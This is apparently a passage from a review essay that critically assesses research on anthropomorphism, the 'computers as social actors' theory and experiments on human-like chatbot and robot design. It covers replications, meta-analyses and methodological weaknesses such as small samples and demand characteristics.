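*Reminders of Social Connection Can Attenuate Anthropomorphism* (Bartz, Tchalova and Fenerci, 2016) reported a more encouraging result. Its 178 participants read about four gadgets, including Clocky, an alarm clock on wheels that rolls away when it goes off. According to Gizmodo, they then answered questions such as whether Clocky had "a mind of its own" or "free will". Lonelier people agreed more that the gadgets had such qualities. So did people with high attachment anxiety, who crave closeness and fear abandonment. Attachment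 anxiety predicted the answers better than loneliness did.

Bartz and her colleagues also found that reminding people of a close, supportive relationship made them anthropomorphize less. This is the paper's most interesting result because it suggests that the need to belong causes anthropomorphism, while the other results are only correlations. It also most needs independent replication, because changing how people judge an alarm clock by first giving them a brief reminder is a lot like the social priming effects that independent teams have failed to reproduce.

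The largest of these tests is a Registered Report, *Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism* (Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues, 2024). The final sample was 885 Americans, recruited online, who answered questions about loneliness, the original gadgets, pets and supernatural beings. The study found "weak-to-no" support for the claim that lonelier people anthropomorphize more. *Weak-to-no evidence for a positive link between loneliness and anthropomorphism* (Chambers, 2024) confirms that none of the data existed until reviewers had accepted the plan.

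With 885 people, even a correlation of 0.10 would be significant about 85% of the time. But this result and the one from Bartz and her colleagues could both be right if the true link is very weak. In a sample of 178, a correlation of only 0.15 is enough for significance, and its confidence interval would reach almost to zero.

### What the questionnaires measured

Protzko, who also reviewed the finished report, said his biggest concern was how low the anthropomorphism scores were. If nearly everyone gives the lowest possible answer to whether an alarm clock has free will, there is almost no variation for loneliness to correlate with, a problem psychologists call a floor effect. Xiao and her colleagues explain in their *Reply to PCIRR S2 decision letter reviews #750* that they couldn't check whether the 2008 participants had answered the same way because the original article didn't give the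 average scores for gadgets.

They also found that their measures of anthropomorphism correlated poorly with one another. This could mean that the questionnaires are noisy. Noise shrinks a correlation in a predictable way:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Reliability runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for perfect measurement. If the loneliness scale had a reliability of 0.8 and the gadget scale only 0.4, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.17, which a study of this size would almost certainly detect. A true correlation of 0.1 would appear as about 0.06, which the study would miss more often than not. Measurement noise could therefore hide a weak link with loneliness but probably not a moderate one, although a severe floor effect could weaken the observed correlation further.

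It could also mean that no general tendency to anthropomorphize exists. Someone who thinks their dog feels guilty may not be inclined to believe in ghosts or to think a clock has free will. In that case, the whole line of research may be a poor guide to how lonely people see chatbots, regardless of its results.

The gadgets are another weakness, because Clocky can't hold a conversation and people may find it less remarkable now than they did in 2008. Xiao and her colleagues accept that this may have contributed to the null result, but point out that critics could just as easily have objected to newer gadgets. The gadgets' age is a serious problem for drawing conclusions about ChatGPT, which none of these studies used, but less of a problem for judging whether the 2008 finding was sound.

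In the report, people who thought a gadget was easier to control also anthropomorphized it less. This fits another part of the theory, that people see minds in things partly to make sense of what they can't predict. But this result is also a correlation, and it could run the other way, since someone who thinks a clock has a will of its own may well conclude that it's hard to control.

In three studies in China, Dang and Liu found that people who felt more connected to others attributed more human traits to robots, the opposite of the loneliness prediction (*Social Connectedness Promotes Robot Anthropomorphism*, 2023). But PsyPost notes that the participants only imagined robots from pictures, descriptions or a very short video. The kind of loneliness may also matter. *How do Lonely, Young Adults Perceive Interactive Technologies With Varying Human-Likeness?*, by Horstmann and Boußard, cites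 earlier findings that people who feel lonely at the moment judge interactive technologies more favourably, while chronically lonely people judge them less favourably. Xiao and her colleagues found no effect, but they measured only chronic loneliness and did not retest the 2008 experiments, which tried to make people feel lonely.

### Looking for company is a different thing

None of this suggests that lonely people avoid chatbots. In *Q&A with Nicholas Epley Part 2*, an interview with Behavioral Scientist, Epley compares loneliness to hunger: it leads people to look for social contact as hunger leads them to look for food. Whether they then see a mind in what they find is a separate question. A lonely person might talk to a chatbot because it will answer, while being quite sure it has no mind, and someone with plenty of friends might suspect that the same chatbot is conscious but use it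 only to fix code.

The evidence that lonely people seek out chatbots is separate too. *When Nobody Around Is Real* (2026) cites a survey by Herbener and Damholdt in which people who felt lonely or poorly supported were more inclined to use chatbots as an emotional outlet. A survey like that can't show whether loneliness led people to use chatbots or chatbot use made them lonelier. Telling these apart takes randomised trials. The finding is compatible with the null result from Xiao and her colleagues, and a regulator could have reason to worry about lonely users even if the loneliness part of the three-factor theory were false. The theory would matter more to someone who wanted to protect those users by reminding them that a chatbot has no mind, because they would learn nothing new from the reminder if they never thought it had one.

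### Computers as social actors

CASA grew out of experiments by Byron Reeves, Clifford Nass and their colleagues in the 1990s. Reeves and Nass argued that human brains evolved in a world where only living things, mostly other people, behaved socially. On their account, the brain therefore reacts to a social cue such as praise in the same way whatever its source, unless the person makes an effort not to. They wrote that "*All* people automatically and unconsciously respond socially and naturally to media".

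They distinguished this from anthropomorphism, which they saw as a conscious belief that something has human qualities. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) notes that people in the CASA experiments responded socially to computers even when they explicitly denied that computers deserved social treatment. This makes the theory hard to test with a survey, because a user who says ChatGPT has no feelings and then thanks it is behaving as CASA predicts.

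*Building a Stronger CASA* (Gambino, Fox and Ratan, 2020) reviews the early findings. People rated a computer more favourably if the experimenter had called it their teammate, and they preferred computers that flattered them. They rated a computer with a female voice as more expert on love and relationships, and one with a male voice as more knowledgeable about computers. Later studies extended the idea to mobile phones, car navigation and robots.

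Nass and his colleagues limited the theory to machines that have enough social cues and that people treat as the source of a message rather than a channel for someone else's. But as Gambino and colleagues point out, nobody has defined how many cues are "enough". This is a problem because anyone can excuse a failed experiment by saying that the machine had too few.

### The politeness experiment

That excuse doesn't apply to the best-known CASA experiment, which Nass and his colleagues published in 1994, because they deliberately removed most of the cues. If a teacher asks you how their lesson went, you will probably be kinder than if a stranger asks you about the teacher. The researchers tested whether people would show the same courtesy to a desktop computer.

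A computer presented each student with 20 facts about American culture, for example that 43% of American teenagers kiss on the first date. It then gave a 12-question test, told every student that they had got the same 8 questions right, and praised its own teaching. Finally, the student rated the session on adjectives such as "helpful", "fun" and "warm", using either the same computer or an identical one in the next room. The computer had no face, voice or name, and referred to itself as "this computer" instead of "I".

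Students who answered on the same computer gave an average rating of 5.6, compared with 4.5 for those who used the other one. Their answers also varied less, which the researchers took as a sign of white lies. Each condition had 10 students, so only a very large difference could have been significant. The published test statistic (t = 3.5) implies a d of about 1.6, larger than the walking-speed effect in Bargh's elderly-words study. The effect may be real, but politeness to a computer would then be one of the stronger effects in social psychology.

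Nearly 30 years later, Heyselaar repeated the experiment with 132 people at Radboud University in the Netherlands, using the original scripts and questions (*The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, 2023). This time, the average rating was 5.7 in both conditions (d = −0.03), and the variation in people's answers was about the same.

| | Per condition | Same computer | Different computer | d |
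|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nass and colleagues, 1994 | 10 and 10 | 5.6 | 4.5 | about 1.6 |
| Heyselaar, 2023 | 74 and 58 | 5.7 | 5.7 | −0.03 |

Heyselaar chose the sample size to give an 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.5. The confidence interval around her result runs from about −0.38 to 0.32, which excludes anything like the 1994 effect but not a small politeness effect, with a d of perhaps 0.2 or 0.3.

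Her article describes the power analysis and links to the data and scripts, but it doesn't mention preregistration. This is less worrying than it would be for a new finding, because the 1994 study had already fixed the procedure, the ratings and the main test, leaving her fewer choices to make after seeing the data. The groups were uneven, but she reports that equalising them doesn't change the conclusion. Still, a single replication with no reported preregistration is weak evidence for the title's claim that the theory is out of date.

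### Did the effect wear off?

Heyselaar thinks the 1994 effect was real and has since disappeared. The students in the original study used computers every day, but mostly for email and word processing. Few people had the internet at home, and a computer that taught students, marked their answers and praised its own performance was new. She argues that people respond socially to a technology while it is novel and stop once they are used to it.

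In support, she cites other studies in which novelty did wear off. At first, children learned more from a robot tutor than from ordinary teaching, but the advantage shrank within three weeks. People who talked to the chatbot Mitsuku over three weeks found it less likable and less believable with each conversation. These findings are relevant, but they concern individuals losing interest over a few weeks. Heyselaar claims that a whole society has changed over decades, so that even a tutoring program a student had never used would no longer seem novel in 2022.

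Heyselaar also sorts earlier CASA studies by how new the machine was. People responded socially to a talking navigation system in 2005, a lost robot in 2016 and Amazon's Alexa, but not to a text-based system in 2003 or robots in 2021. The pattern isn't very convincing, because it seems to require robots to be the familiar technology and smartphones the new one. Most people in 2021 had still never lived with a robot, while almost everyone owned a smartphone by 2018, when Carolus and colleagues reported that people were polite to smartphones. Heyselaar also judged novelty after the results were known, which makes it easy to fit almost any set of findings.

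Leichtmann and Nitsch, who later co-wrote *Crisis Ahead?*, ran a conceptual replication of the politeness experiment in which people evaluated a robot. They found no politeness effect either. This result is also hard to reconcile with the novelty explanation, under which a robot should have been a good candidate for politeness.

A simpler explanation is that the 1994 result was a fluke or a large exaggeration. The 2023 null result is equally consistent with an effect that has since vanished and one that was always close to zero. The two studies also had different participants, and Dutch students may care less than Americans about a lesson on American teenagers.

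*Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, a later preprint, offers better evidence that the effect depends on generation. It reports no effect in adults aged 18 to 29, but finds one in older adults, particularly those aged 43 to 51. The Stanford students of 1994 would now be close to that age. People who grew up before computers behaved socially could still be treating them with some courtesy. But simple familiarity doesn't obviously explain why the effect would be strongest in a nine-year band, rather than in everyone above a certain age. Flexible analysis could also produce a band like that, so the finding needs a preregistered test with the same age groups. If the result holds up, it would still contradict the original claim that all people respond this way.

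### Or were people polite to both computers?

Heyselaar also suggests that her participants may have been polite in both rooms because people now often assume that computers share everything through the internet. They may have thought the tutoring computer would see their ratings even if they typed them next door.

The averages fit this surprisingly well. Both ratings came out at 5.7, almost the same as the polite 5.6 of 1994. If people had stopped being polite to computers, both might have fallen to that year's frank 4.5. But the comparison is shaky, because the 4.5 came from 10 American students, and a different group might have liked the lesson more. A rating of 5.7 is also close to the middle of a nine-point scale, so it isn't especially flattering.

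In the original experiment, a third group of 10 students gave their ratings with pencil and paper, which no computer could read. Heyselaar left this condition out, reasoning that people may answer differently on paper anyway. That's a fair concern, but without the condition we can't tell whether people in her experiment were polite to both computers or to neither. A new study could keep everyone on a screen and tell some of them, credibly, that the second computer is offline. It could also ask participants afterwards who they thought would see their answers, although, according to CASA, people don't know why they were polite.

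The objection is plausible but has not yet been tested. It can explain the lack of a difference without rejecting CASA, but only if people are polite to a whole network of machines.

### Could CASA still be right about chatbots?

CASA might be wrong about how few cues it takes to produce a social response and still be right that people respond socially when there are many. A chatbot answers questions about itself, remembers earlier remarks and apologises for mistakes, while the computer used in 1994 ran through a fixed script. *The User-In-Context Framework* similarly argues that the original experiments typically used single sessions with fixed-rule machines and weren't designed to explain personalised ones.

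This defence is different from Heyselaar's novelty explanation, though people often use the two together. Petrasch and Jucks (2026), in *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, expect CASA to apply to chatbots both because chatbots are still emerging and because their social cues are more advanced. But if social responses depend on novelty, they should be weakest in people who use chatbots every day, whereas if they depend on cues, daily use shouldn't matter much. About two-thirds of the students in their sample described their experience with chatbots as extensive or very extensive, so text chatbots were hardly new to them. Only about 14% said the same of the voice version, so it was still new to most of the students.

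Gambino and colleagues revise the theory differently. They think people have learned separate habits for dealing with machines, which they call human-media scripts, and apply those without thinking instead of the rules they use for people. This is sensible, and it would explain why someone might bark an order at Alexa and then say please to a waiter. It also makes the theory harder to refute, because any polite user can be said to follow a human script and any rude one a machine script. To make the revised theory testable, its proponents need to specify in advance which script people will use.

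### Direct tests with language models

Petrasch and Jucks showed 327 students short recordings of conversations with ChatGPT's voice function. In one, a student called Hannah asks how long the cafeteria will be open, and the chatbot tells her she has another 30 minutes. Depending on the version, she then gets her lunch or finds the doors locked. Either way, she tells the chatbot, "Thanks for sending me to the cafeteria", in the same neutral tone. Participants who knew about the locked doors tended to think the chatbot would take the remark as sarcastic, although it had no information about what had happened. Keysar had earlier found that people make the same mistake about other people.

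The experiment was preregistered and large enough to detect a small effect, so the finding is probably sound. It's less clear whether the finding supports CASA. The participants were watching other people's conversations, and the experiment had no human listener for comparison. They may also have made the mistake because it's hard to ignore something you know, whoever or whatever is listening. To show a social response, researchers would need to find that people make the mistake more often with a chatbot than with, say, a search engine.

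*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) tested the theory's central claim more directly by changing what people believed about their partner. For 15 minutes, students exchanged answers to increasingly personal questions with a partner they couldn't see. The partner's answers were written beforehand, either by real people or by PaLM 2, a Google language model playing invented students. In the part of the study with 334 people, the researchers told some participants that the partner was human and others that it was an AI, regardless of which was true.

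People who thought their partner was an AI felt less close to their partner and wrote shorter answers, but they still felt some closeness. When AI and human partners were both labelled human, the AI's answers produced more closeness than the real people's, apparently because the AI's answers disclosed more. The label should have made little difference if people apply human rules regardless of what they know. But if they treated AI as a mere tool, we wouldn't expect them to feel close to a partner labelled as AI. The result therefore supports a weaker form of CASA, in which people respond socially to an AI but less strongly than they would to a person.

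The results may not support even that conclusion. The AI's answers described a student with a name, a home and a degree subject, so participants may have felt close to that character without treating the AI as a person, much as readers can feel close to a character in a novel. Participants also rated their closeness after a task designed to create it, so some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

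Kleinert and colleagues preregistered their analyses, which makes the effect of the label easier to trust. But the partner's answers didn't depend on what participants wrote, so nobody in the study had a live conversation with an AI.

People also hold AI systems to somewhat different standards of fairness. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) used the Dictator Game, in which one player divides some money and the other must accept the split. Participants judged how socially appropriate each possible split was when made by a person or by a language model acting on a person's behalf. They considered an equal split the most appropriate in both cases, but their judgements differed between the human and the model. Participants were giving considered opinions, however, while CASA is a theory about what people do without thinking.

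Politeness in actual conversations is closer to what Nass and his colleagues had in mind. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) cites Lazebnik and colleagues (2025), who found that people become less polite to an AI as an interaction goes on, and that this happens faster than between two humans. It also cites Lumer and Buschmeier (2023), who found that people softened their requests to human partners and were more direct with an AI. Perhaps people start with the habits they use for each other and drop them when they have no effect. That would still be a kind of social response, but it would change with experience within a single conversation, which the original theory doesn't allow.

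None of these studies repeats the 1994 experiment with a chatbot, which would be fairly easy. After a lesson with a chatbot, some people would rate it in the same conversation, and others would rate it on a separate form that they had good reason to believe the chatbot would never receive. As in the earlier trust example, each group would need about 175 people for a good chance of detecting a modest effect. Comparing newcomers with daily users would require more people, but it would help show whether any politeness depends on the chatbot being new to the user.

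## Experiments on human-like design, and what pooling them shows

Most experiments on human-like machines test a design directly and a theory such as CASA only indirectly. Researchers give one version of a chatbot or robot human-like features, such as a name, a face, a voice, first-person speech or expressions of feeling, and leave them out of another. They then ask people how much they like and trust the version they met, and whether they would use it again. Pooled results from hundreds of these experiments show that human-like design improves ratings a little on average, but the largest experiments suggest that higher ratings of human-likeness don't reliably lead to more trust.

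### The standard experiment

*High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust* (Huo, Li and Lin, 2026) reports a typical recent experiment. 536 people in China watched a video in which an AI presenter explained the health risks of poor sleep. Half saw a more human-like presenter than the other half did. Both versions gave the same advice, carried an "AI-generated" label and paused occasionally for the viewer to press one of two buttons. Straight afterwards, viewers used seven-point scales to rate how socially present and credible the presenter seemed, how far they trusted the information and whether they intended to use it.

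Viewers of the human-like version rated social presence higher. Viewers were randomly assigned to a version, so the design probably caused the difference. But the versions differed in the realism of the face, the gestures, the style of speech and the length of the video, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered.

The result for trust is harder to interpret. Huo and colleagues found no significant direct effect of the design on trust, meaning no effect beyond what passed through presence and credibility. They did find a significant indirect effect, which multiplies three links:

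indirect effect = (design → presence) × (presence → credibility) × (credibility → trust)

Only the first link comes from random assignment. The other two are correlations between ratings that people gave in the same sitting, and someone who rates one thing generously tends to rate the others generously too. If the three links were 0.3, 0.6 and 0.6, the indirect effect would be about 0.11, even if the last two reflected only this generosity. Huo and her co-authors accept that their model can't establish the causal order. A more direct test would compare average trust between the two groups, which random assignment made similar in other respects.

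### What ratings miss

The usual safety concern is that someone will act on a wrong answer because the machine that gave it seemed human. A trust rating can't detect this misplaced trust, because it doesn't show whether the person would check the answer or whether the answer deserved trust.

Ratings of intention are no better. In the sleep study, "adoption intention" included willingness to apply the advice, look for more evidence and consult a professional, so someone who planned to check everything with a doctor could get a high score. Few researchers measure what happens later. In a meta-analysis of how well health chatbots communicate, Qin and colleagues (2025) found too few studies of actual health outcomes to be confident about the effect on them.

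Researchers could test for misplaced trust by making a human-like chatbot and a plain one give some wrong answers and counting how often people follow them. If people followed more of the human-like chatbot's wrong answers, that would be much stronger evidence of a safety problem than an extra half-point on a trust scale.

### How demand characteristics arise

Ratings are also vulnerable to demand characteristics, the hints that let participants guess what a study is testing. For example, a woman might chat with a bot called Emma that keeps asking about her day, then be asked how warm, caring and human Emma seemed. She can easily guess that the researchers made Emma warm on purpose and want to know whether it worked. She might then raise her rating to be helpful, or lower it because she dislikes being steered. The question might also make her notice warmth she would otherwise have ignored.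 *Sixty years after Orne's American Psychologist article* compares the beliefs participants form in this way to contamination in a Petri dish, because they can change a study's outcome without the researcher realising.

Comparing two groups removes the effect of hints only when both groups receive them. In this example, the friendly name and the questions are hints that people using the plain chatbot don't get. Neither random assignment nor a larger sample can solve this problem. A larger sample would only make the estimate of the combined effect of warmth and guesswork more precise.

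Iarygina, Hornbæk and Mottelson (2025), in *Demand characteristics in human–computer experiments*, say that researchers in this field often don't control for demand characteristics. One reason is that a computer runs the session, which seems to rule out some of the biases a human experimenter would bring. Another is that researchers who measure performance often ignore demand characteristics because they believe these mainly affect opinions.

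Showing each person only one version makes the study's purpose harder to guess, and researchers can ask participants at the end what they thought it was. Measuring something that requires participants to give up time or money also helps, since most people will be less willing to do that to please a researcher than to tick a higher number.

### The average effect for chatbots

*The effects of human-like social cues on social responses* (Klein, 2025) is the largest meta-analysis of text-chatbot experiments, covering 800 effects from 142 papers and 41,642 people. The average effect was g = 0.36 (confidence interval 0.27 to 0.44), where g is almost the same as d but has a small correction for sample size. With an effect of this size, a person who used a human-like chatbot would respond more favourably than a person who used a plain one about 60% of the time.

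Klein calls this a small effect. Human-like cues improved attitudes, perceptions, emotions, rapport, trust and behaviour, but by different amounts and under different conditions. The overall figure combines these outcomes, so it doesn't show how much a chatbot's name changes what people do. Most of the effect could come from people rating a chatbot with human features as more human, which would show little more than that they noticed the features.

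The confidence interval describes the average effect, and effects in individual experiments must vary far more. The 800 effects came from 199 datasets with an average of 209 people each. If the true effect were the same in every dataset, the interval would run from only about 0.34 to 0.38. The published interval is more than four times as wide. On simple assumptions, such as equal weight for each dataset, this implies that true effects vary with a standard deviation of about 0.6, and that roughly a quarter of human-like designs would make responses worse. This is only a rough calculation, but it suggests that adding a human-like feature doesn't reliably improve responses.

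Publication bias may also have raised the average. If the true effect were 0.15 in every study and journals printed only significant positive results, published studies of 209 people would show an average effect of about 0.35, almost exactly what Klein found. The actual selection can't have been that strict, because Klein also searched for unpublished research. But that search couldn't correct for selective analysis within studies, and the average is probably still too high.

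### Human-like robots

The corresponding meta-analysis for robots, by Roesler and colleagues in 2021, covered 78 studies and 5,973 people, according to *Crisis Ahead?*. The reported effects were mostly small to moderate, as in the other robot meta-analyses reviewed in that paper. The average study had about 77 people. A study of that size with two separate groups needs a d of about 0.45 to reach significance, compared with about 0.27 for the average chatbot dataset. Published robot effects are therefore likely to be more inflated than chatbot effects, even if the averages look similar.

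The uncanny valley hypothesis holds that people like robots more as they become more human-like, up to a point, and then start to find them unpleasant. *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*, a meta-analysis by Mara and colleagues, describes the evidence for this as inconclusive. It pooled 131 evaluations of robots from 49 studies, half of which had 21 participants or fewer. If the hypothesis is right, a study comparing a crude robot with a moderately human-like one will find that people prefer the more human-like robot, and a study comparing a moderately human-like robot with a near-perfect copy of a person will find that people prefer the less human-like one. Averaging the two results would hide both effects.

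### AI partners compared with human ones

Other studies test how socially people treat machines by comparing a machine with a real person. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 162 such studies and pooled 146 of them. It included chatbots, virtual characters and robots, but only where the machine performed its task as well as the human partner. In the table, a negative number means a lower response to the machine than to the person.

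| Response | g | 95% confidence interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing the partner as able to act intentionally | −0.71 | −1.16 to −0.25 | 11 |
| Helping or sharing with the partner | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 | 9 |
| Rating the partner as competent | −0.46 | −0.61 to −0.30 | 23 |
| Rating the partner as likeable | −0.35 | −0.54 to −0.16 | 28 |
| Saying they trust the partner | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 | 25 |
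| Behaving as if they trust the partner | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 | 18 |
| Disclosing personal information | 0.03 | −0.16 to 0.21 | 9 |

People trusted machines about as much as they trusted humans, but attributed much less intention to the machines. Trust therefore doesn't seem to require believing that a machine has a mind like a person's; people also trust lifts and calculators. The finding weakens the common AI safety argument that making chatbots seem less human would make people trust them less.

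The helping result is fairly consistent across studies, and it counts against the strong version of CASA, which predicts that people will treat machines as they treat each other. Some of the result may be common sense, because a computer has no use for money shared with it in an economic game. Zhou and colleagues found little sign of publication bias overall, but they tested for it only where they had at least ten studies, which excluded the helping result.

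Their review also gives a reason to be wary of studies in which people only imagine an interaction. When participants read a description of a partner, they rated machines much lower than humans on qualities such as rapport and empathy (g = −0.71). When they interacted in real time, there was almost no difference (g = 0.08). But only five studies used descriptions, and those studies may also have asked different questions. Three studies in the review asked how committed the partner was to a customer's needs, and these showed an especially large disadvantage for machines.

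Even in some of the real-time studies, a hidden person controlled the machine instead of an AI, a method called Wizard-of-Oz. This method works well for studying what people do when they believe they are talking to a machine, but it is poorly suited to finding out how they respond to a language model's particular mistakes and habits. The studies also date from 2003 to 2024, so many of the machines were much less capable than current chatbots.

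### How robot researchers work

A pooled average is only as reliable as the studies behind it, and the methods of robot research have been poor. Besides the small samples, *Crisis Ahead?* found that many authors left out effect sizes, averages or measures of variation, so other researchers had to drop some studies from their meta-analyses. Some authors used their own questionnaires without showing that these were reliable. Preregistration was rare as of 2022, though it had increased over the previous three years.

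The most useful direct test comes from Ullman and colleagues, who doubted one of their own robot findings because it came from only 42 people. They ran three larger studies. One used the same robot with 200 people, another used a different robot with 140 people, and the third compared the results online, with 396 people. None reproduced most of the original results, and the researchers concluded that their main finding had been a false positive. This is one finding, chosen because they already doubted it, so we can't infer a failure rate for the field from it. But in several of the robot meta-analyses, the typical study had fewer than 42 people.

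Replication is also unusually difficult with robots. They are expensive, many are one-off prototypes, and another laboratory may not be able to get the same machine or run its software. Strait and colleagues coordinated studies of a robot in Germany, the United States and Mexico by sharing detailed instructions and code. They reproduced an effect on how people respond when they share a simple task with a partner. They also wanted to test how people perceived the robot, but two of the three teams lost the data needed for that test.

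### Does a robot make people feel watched?

Social facilitation is the claim that people perform differently when someone else is present, usually better on easy tasks and worse on hard ones. The idea dates to 1898, when Triplett noticed that cyclists rode faster against rivals. Riether and colleagues tested whether a robot could have the same effect. On three of four tasks, people performed better with a robot or a human in the room than alone. Riether's team found no significant difference between the robot's effect and the human's, and concluded that people see robots as social beings.

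Irfan, Kennedy and colleagues (2018), in *Social Psychology and Human-Robot Interaction*, planned to compare two robots in this way, but first wanted to confirm that a human observer had an effect. In one experiment, 45 people matched coloured shapes and answered questions about a story, either alone or with someone watching. They performed about the same in both conditions. In another, 31 people earned 20 pence for each sum they got right, and a supposed software glitch kept showing them the answers. They appeared to cheat on 24% of the sums with an observer present and 22% without one. The researchers stopped there and never tested the robots.

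This isn't a failure to replicate social facilitation by robots, though others sometimes cite it as one, and it isn't strong evidence against social facilitation by humans either. An older meta-analysis by Bond and Titus put the average effects at between 0.03 and 0.36. With 45 people, the first experiment had only about a one in five chance of detecting even the largest of these. The shape-matching task was also so easy that people got 98% or 99% right in both conditions, leaving almost no room for improvement.

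In the second experiment, people who were alone said they felt more observed than people who had an observer sitting opposite them. Irfan and colleagues think that simply being in a study may have made everyone feel watched. If so, adding a robot might change very little in a laboratory, even if it would affect people at home. The older evidence has a similar flaw, because the experimenter was in the room during the "alone" condition in 96 of the 241 studies that Bond and Titus reviewed.

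It is therefore still unclear whether robots cause social facilitation. Detecting an effect of 0.36 would take about 120 people per group, and detecting an effect of 0.2 would take nearly 400. Some participants would also have to work without feeling that the experimenter was monitoring them, which is hard to achieve when they have just signed a consent form.

### One researcher's view of human-AI experiments

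Newer research on AI may have the same problems. In *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, Collins (2025) describes reading hundreds of experimental papers while looking for ways to use AI in financial decisions. Fewer than 10% had openly available data, and he found small samples, weak theories and hardly any preregistration. When he emailed authors for materials, about 20% replied within a day, but most never answered. He notes that several major computing conferences encourage authors to share materials but don't require it.

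This is only one researcher's impression. Collins didn't draw a systematic sample of papers, and he was mostly reading about how people use AI advice, which overlaps only partly with research on human-like design. Still, the problems he describes closely match those in robot research. He doesn't expect a wave of failed replications to expose them, because many experiments depend on custom software that would cost too much to rebuild. A lack of failed replications in this field could therefore just mean that nobody has tried to repeat the experiments.

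### Large experiments with live conversation

A few recent experiments avoid many of these problems. In their first experiment, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that most people rated a chatbot as conscious. They ran their second with 2,400 people in the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. On a five-point scale, people rated the most human-like chatbot 0.39 points higher for being "humanlike" than the plainest one. They also sent it more messages (d = 0.25), but gave it almost exactly the same number of points in the trust game (d = 0.002).

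The trust result is much stronger than an ordinary non-significant result, because with about 600 people per group the researchers could rule out an effect of 0.20 or larger in either direction. Self-reported trust didn't rise significantly either.

The game measured a narrow kind of trust, though. Each person received 100 points, worth real money, and chose how many to send to the chatbot. The points they sent tripled, and the chatbot then decided how many to return. Participants knew that it was trying to maximise its own points, so sending points was a bet that it would share. Someone could believe everything the chatbot said and still send nothing. The conversations were about everyday subjects such as food. Neither the game nor these conversations show what would happen if a human-like chatbot gave someone bad medical advice.

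The friendlier chatbot also asked more follow-up questions, so people may have sent the extra messages simply because they had more to answer. A company that wants people to keep chatting might not care why they wrote more, but the finding doesn't show that anyone felt closer to the chatbot.

The researchers wrote a plan for this experiment, but found out after collecting the data that an upload problem had kept it from being preregistered. They say they followed the plan and marked any departures, which readers have to take on trust. Three of the four authors work for Google, which sells conversational AI and might welcome evidence that human-like design is harmless. The researchers published the data, so critics can check the analysis.

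The differences between countries need more caution than the overall result. Brazilians responded to human-like versions with more engagement and more self-reported trust, while one human-like version made Japanese participants trust the chatbot less. Each country had only about 100 people per version, enough to reliably detect an effect of 0.40 but not one much smaller. The researchers also examined six outcomes for three versions in six countries, and about five of these 108 comparisons would be significant by chance even if there were no real effects. Schimmelpfennig and his co-authors call the country results exploratory, but also use them to argue that AI rules should take account of culture. That may be sensible, but the claim about Japan and Brazil needs a preregistered test first.

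Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) preregistered their main experiment in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They made a language model more or less friendly, by degrees, by directly changing its internal activity. Its behaviour ranged from cold and formal to showing emotion, claiming to have life experiences and trying to build a relationship. They assigned 2,028 UK adults to different settings and had them talk to the model every weekday for four weeks.

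Averaged over the month, people rated the relationship-seeking versions about 7 points more engaging and 5 points more likeable on a 100-point scale, but no more helpful. At the end, they could spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did. This is a better measure than another questionnaire because people had to give up time to do it. The relationship-seeking versions didn't produce significantly more goodbyes on average than the cold ones.

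That average combines effects that rose and then fell as the model became friendlier. Goodbyes were most common with a moderately friendly model, and ratings also peaked there. This pattern could explain some of the variation in Klein's meta-analysis. Two research teams might both compare a "low" and a "high" level of human-likeness and get opposite results because one team's "high" was past the peak.

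Smaller experiments give a more mixed picture of trust. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026), 115 people had more than 2,000 interactions with chatbots that varied in warmth, competence and empathy. Warmth and "cognitive" empathy (roughly, the ability to understand what someone feels) both predicted trust. The effects were stronger for personal subjects such as relationship advice, which might explain why Schimmelpfennig's team found no effect in conversations about dinner. But people who use many chatbots in a row can also compare them and guess what the researchers are changing.

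*The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) tested a chatbot with eight personalities and found no significant difference in how much people trusted them. The p-value was 0.06, so this is weak evidence of no effect. The result could differ from Kadambi's because of the personality traits chosen, the subjects people discussed or chance. A large experiment that gave each person personal advice from one chatbot and measured whether they followed the advice would be more informative than another set of ratings.

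### Seeming human and having a mind

People can find a chatbot human-like without believing that it has a mind. In the six-country experiment, the human-like design raised ratings of "humanlike" but had no significant effect on ratings of "conscious", "intelligent" or "competent".

Kirk and colleagues asked participants whether AI seemed conscious when they interacted with it, and separately whether it really was conscious, could feel emotions and could experience pleasure and pain. After a month, people who had used relationship-seeking models scored 11 points higher on the first measure than people who had used cold ones, but only 5 points higher on the second. Most participants still thought AI wasn't truly conscious.

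Even so, 5 points is a real change in belief, and the six-country experiment found none. Length of exposure may explain the difference, since a separate study by Kirk's team found no significant change in belief after a single conversation. What the chatbots said may also matter, because Kirk's friendliest models claimed to have had experiences, while Schimmelpfennig's team told their chatbot not to claim human characteristics. Hearing a machine describe its feelings for a month gives people a reason, though a poor one, to think it has some. Future experiments should vary these claims separately from warmth, because a company could easily ban the claims and keep the friendly tone.

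### Telling people what to expect

In some experiments, everyone talks to the same chatbot, but researchers first tell some people that it cares about them and others that it is manipulative. Researchers sometimes call this "priming" beliefs about AI, an unfortunate name because it suggests a link to the social priming studies that failed to replicate.

The failures of social priming are no reason to doubt that instructions work. The old-age words in Bargh's walking experiment were meant to slow students down without their noticing. By contrast, a statement that a chatbot cares about its users is an instruction, which people can understand and use deliberately when they judge what the chatbot says. A diner likewise reads a glowing review differently after learning that the restaurant paid for it.

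Kleinert and colleagues' experiment on closeness included an instruction of this sort. The researchers varied whether a person or an AI had written the partner's answers and, separately, whether they told participants that the partner was a person or an AI. This label affected both how much participants wrote and how close they said they felt. An AI label on a persuasive message is another such instruction.

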